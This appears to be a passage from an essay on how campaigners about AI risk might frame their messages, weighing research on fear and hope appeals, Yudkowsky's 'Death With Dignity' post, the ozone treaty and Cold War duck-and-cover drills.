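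People who favor hopeful messages often draw on research about other subjects. The psychologist Per Espen Stoknes argues that apocalyptic stories about the climate have made people feel guilty, deny the problem and disengage. A 2012 meta-analysis found that messages about the benefits of healthy habits, such as exercising or giving up smoking, promoted those habits better than messages about the harms of unhealthy ones. Tannenbaum's team found that fear appeals also encouraged prevention, with an average effect of 0.27. Both results can be true, since a frightening message could work better than a bland one and worse than a hopeful one.

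Research on frightening messages mostly supports giving people one kind of hope, which is that they can do something about the danger. Efficacy statements offer this hope. A picture of a world without Alzheimer's offers a different kind, about how good the future could be. Someone moved by that picture may well want AI companies to hurry, which is the opposite of what many advocates are asking for.

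One of the eleven approaches in the climate experiment came closer to testing efficacy, by telling participants about cases in which collective action had succeeded. This approach increased support for climate policy among people with moderate to high belief in climate change, and strengthened belief even among sceptics. AI campaigners could use the treaty that protected the ozone layer in the same way, provided they admit that it dealt with an easier problem.

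The main argument against offering hope is that it would be dishonest for a writer who has none. On 1 April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky published a post announcing a "Death With Dignity" strategy for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the organisation he co-founded. His pessimism was sincere, despite the April Fools' Day date. He expected humanity to fail, and proposed that people work to improve its slim chances anyway because that would be a more dignified way to die. Witte would predict that many readers will avoid such a message. Yudkowsky could fairly answer that he was reporting what he believed, and that he shouldn't reassure people he thinks are about to die, even if they want comfort.

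Authorities have also long given frightened people something to do, whether or not it helps. In the 1950s, American schools showed children a film in which a cartoon turtle named Bert taught them to duck and cover in a nuclear attack. Ducking could protect children several miles from the explosion from flying glass, but it would not protect those close to the bomb. The historian Guy Oakes argued that civil defence was meant less to teach survival than to preserve the feeling that somebody was in control.

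Advocates who want to avoid Bert's mistake need to suggest an action that might reduce the danger. The research suggests asking people for one specific, one-time action, such as writing to a senator about a particular bill. Whether the letter would help depends on whether governments can slow AI down or make it safer, and advocates disagree about that at least as much as they disagree about hope.
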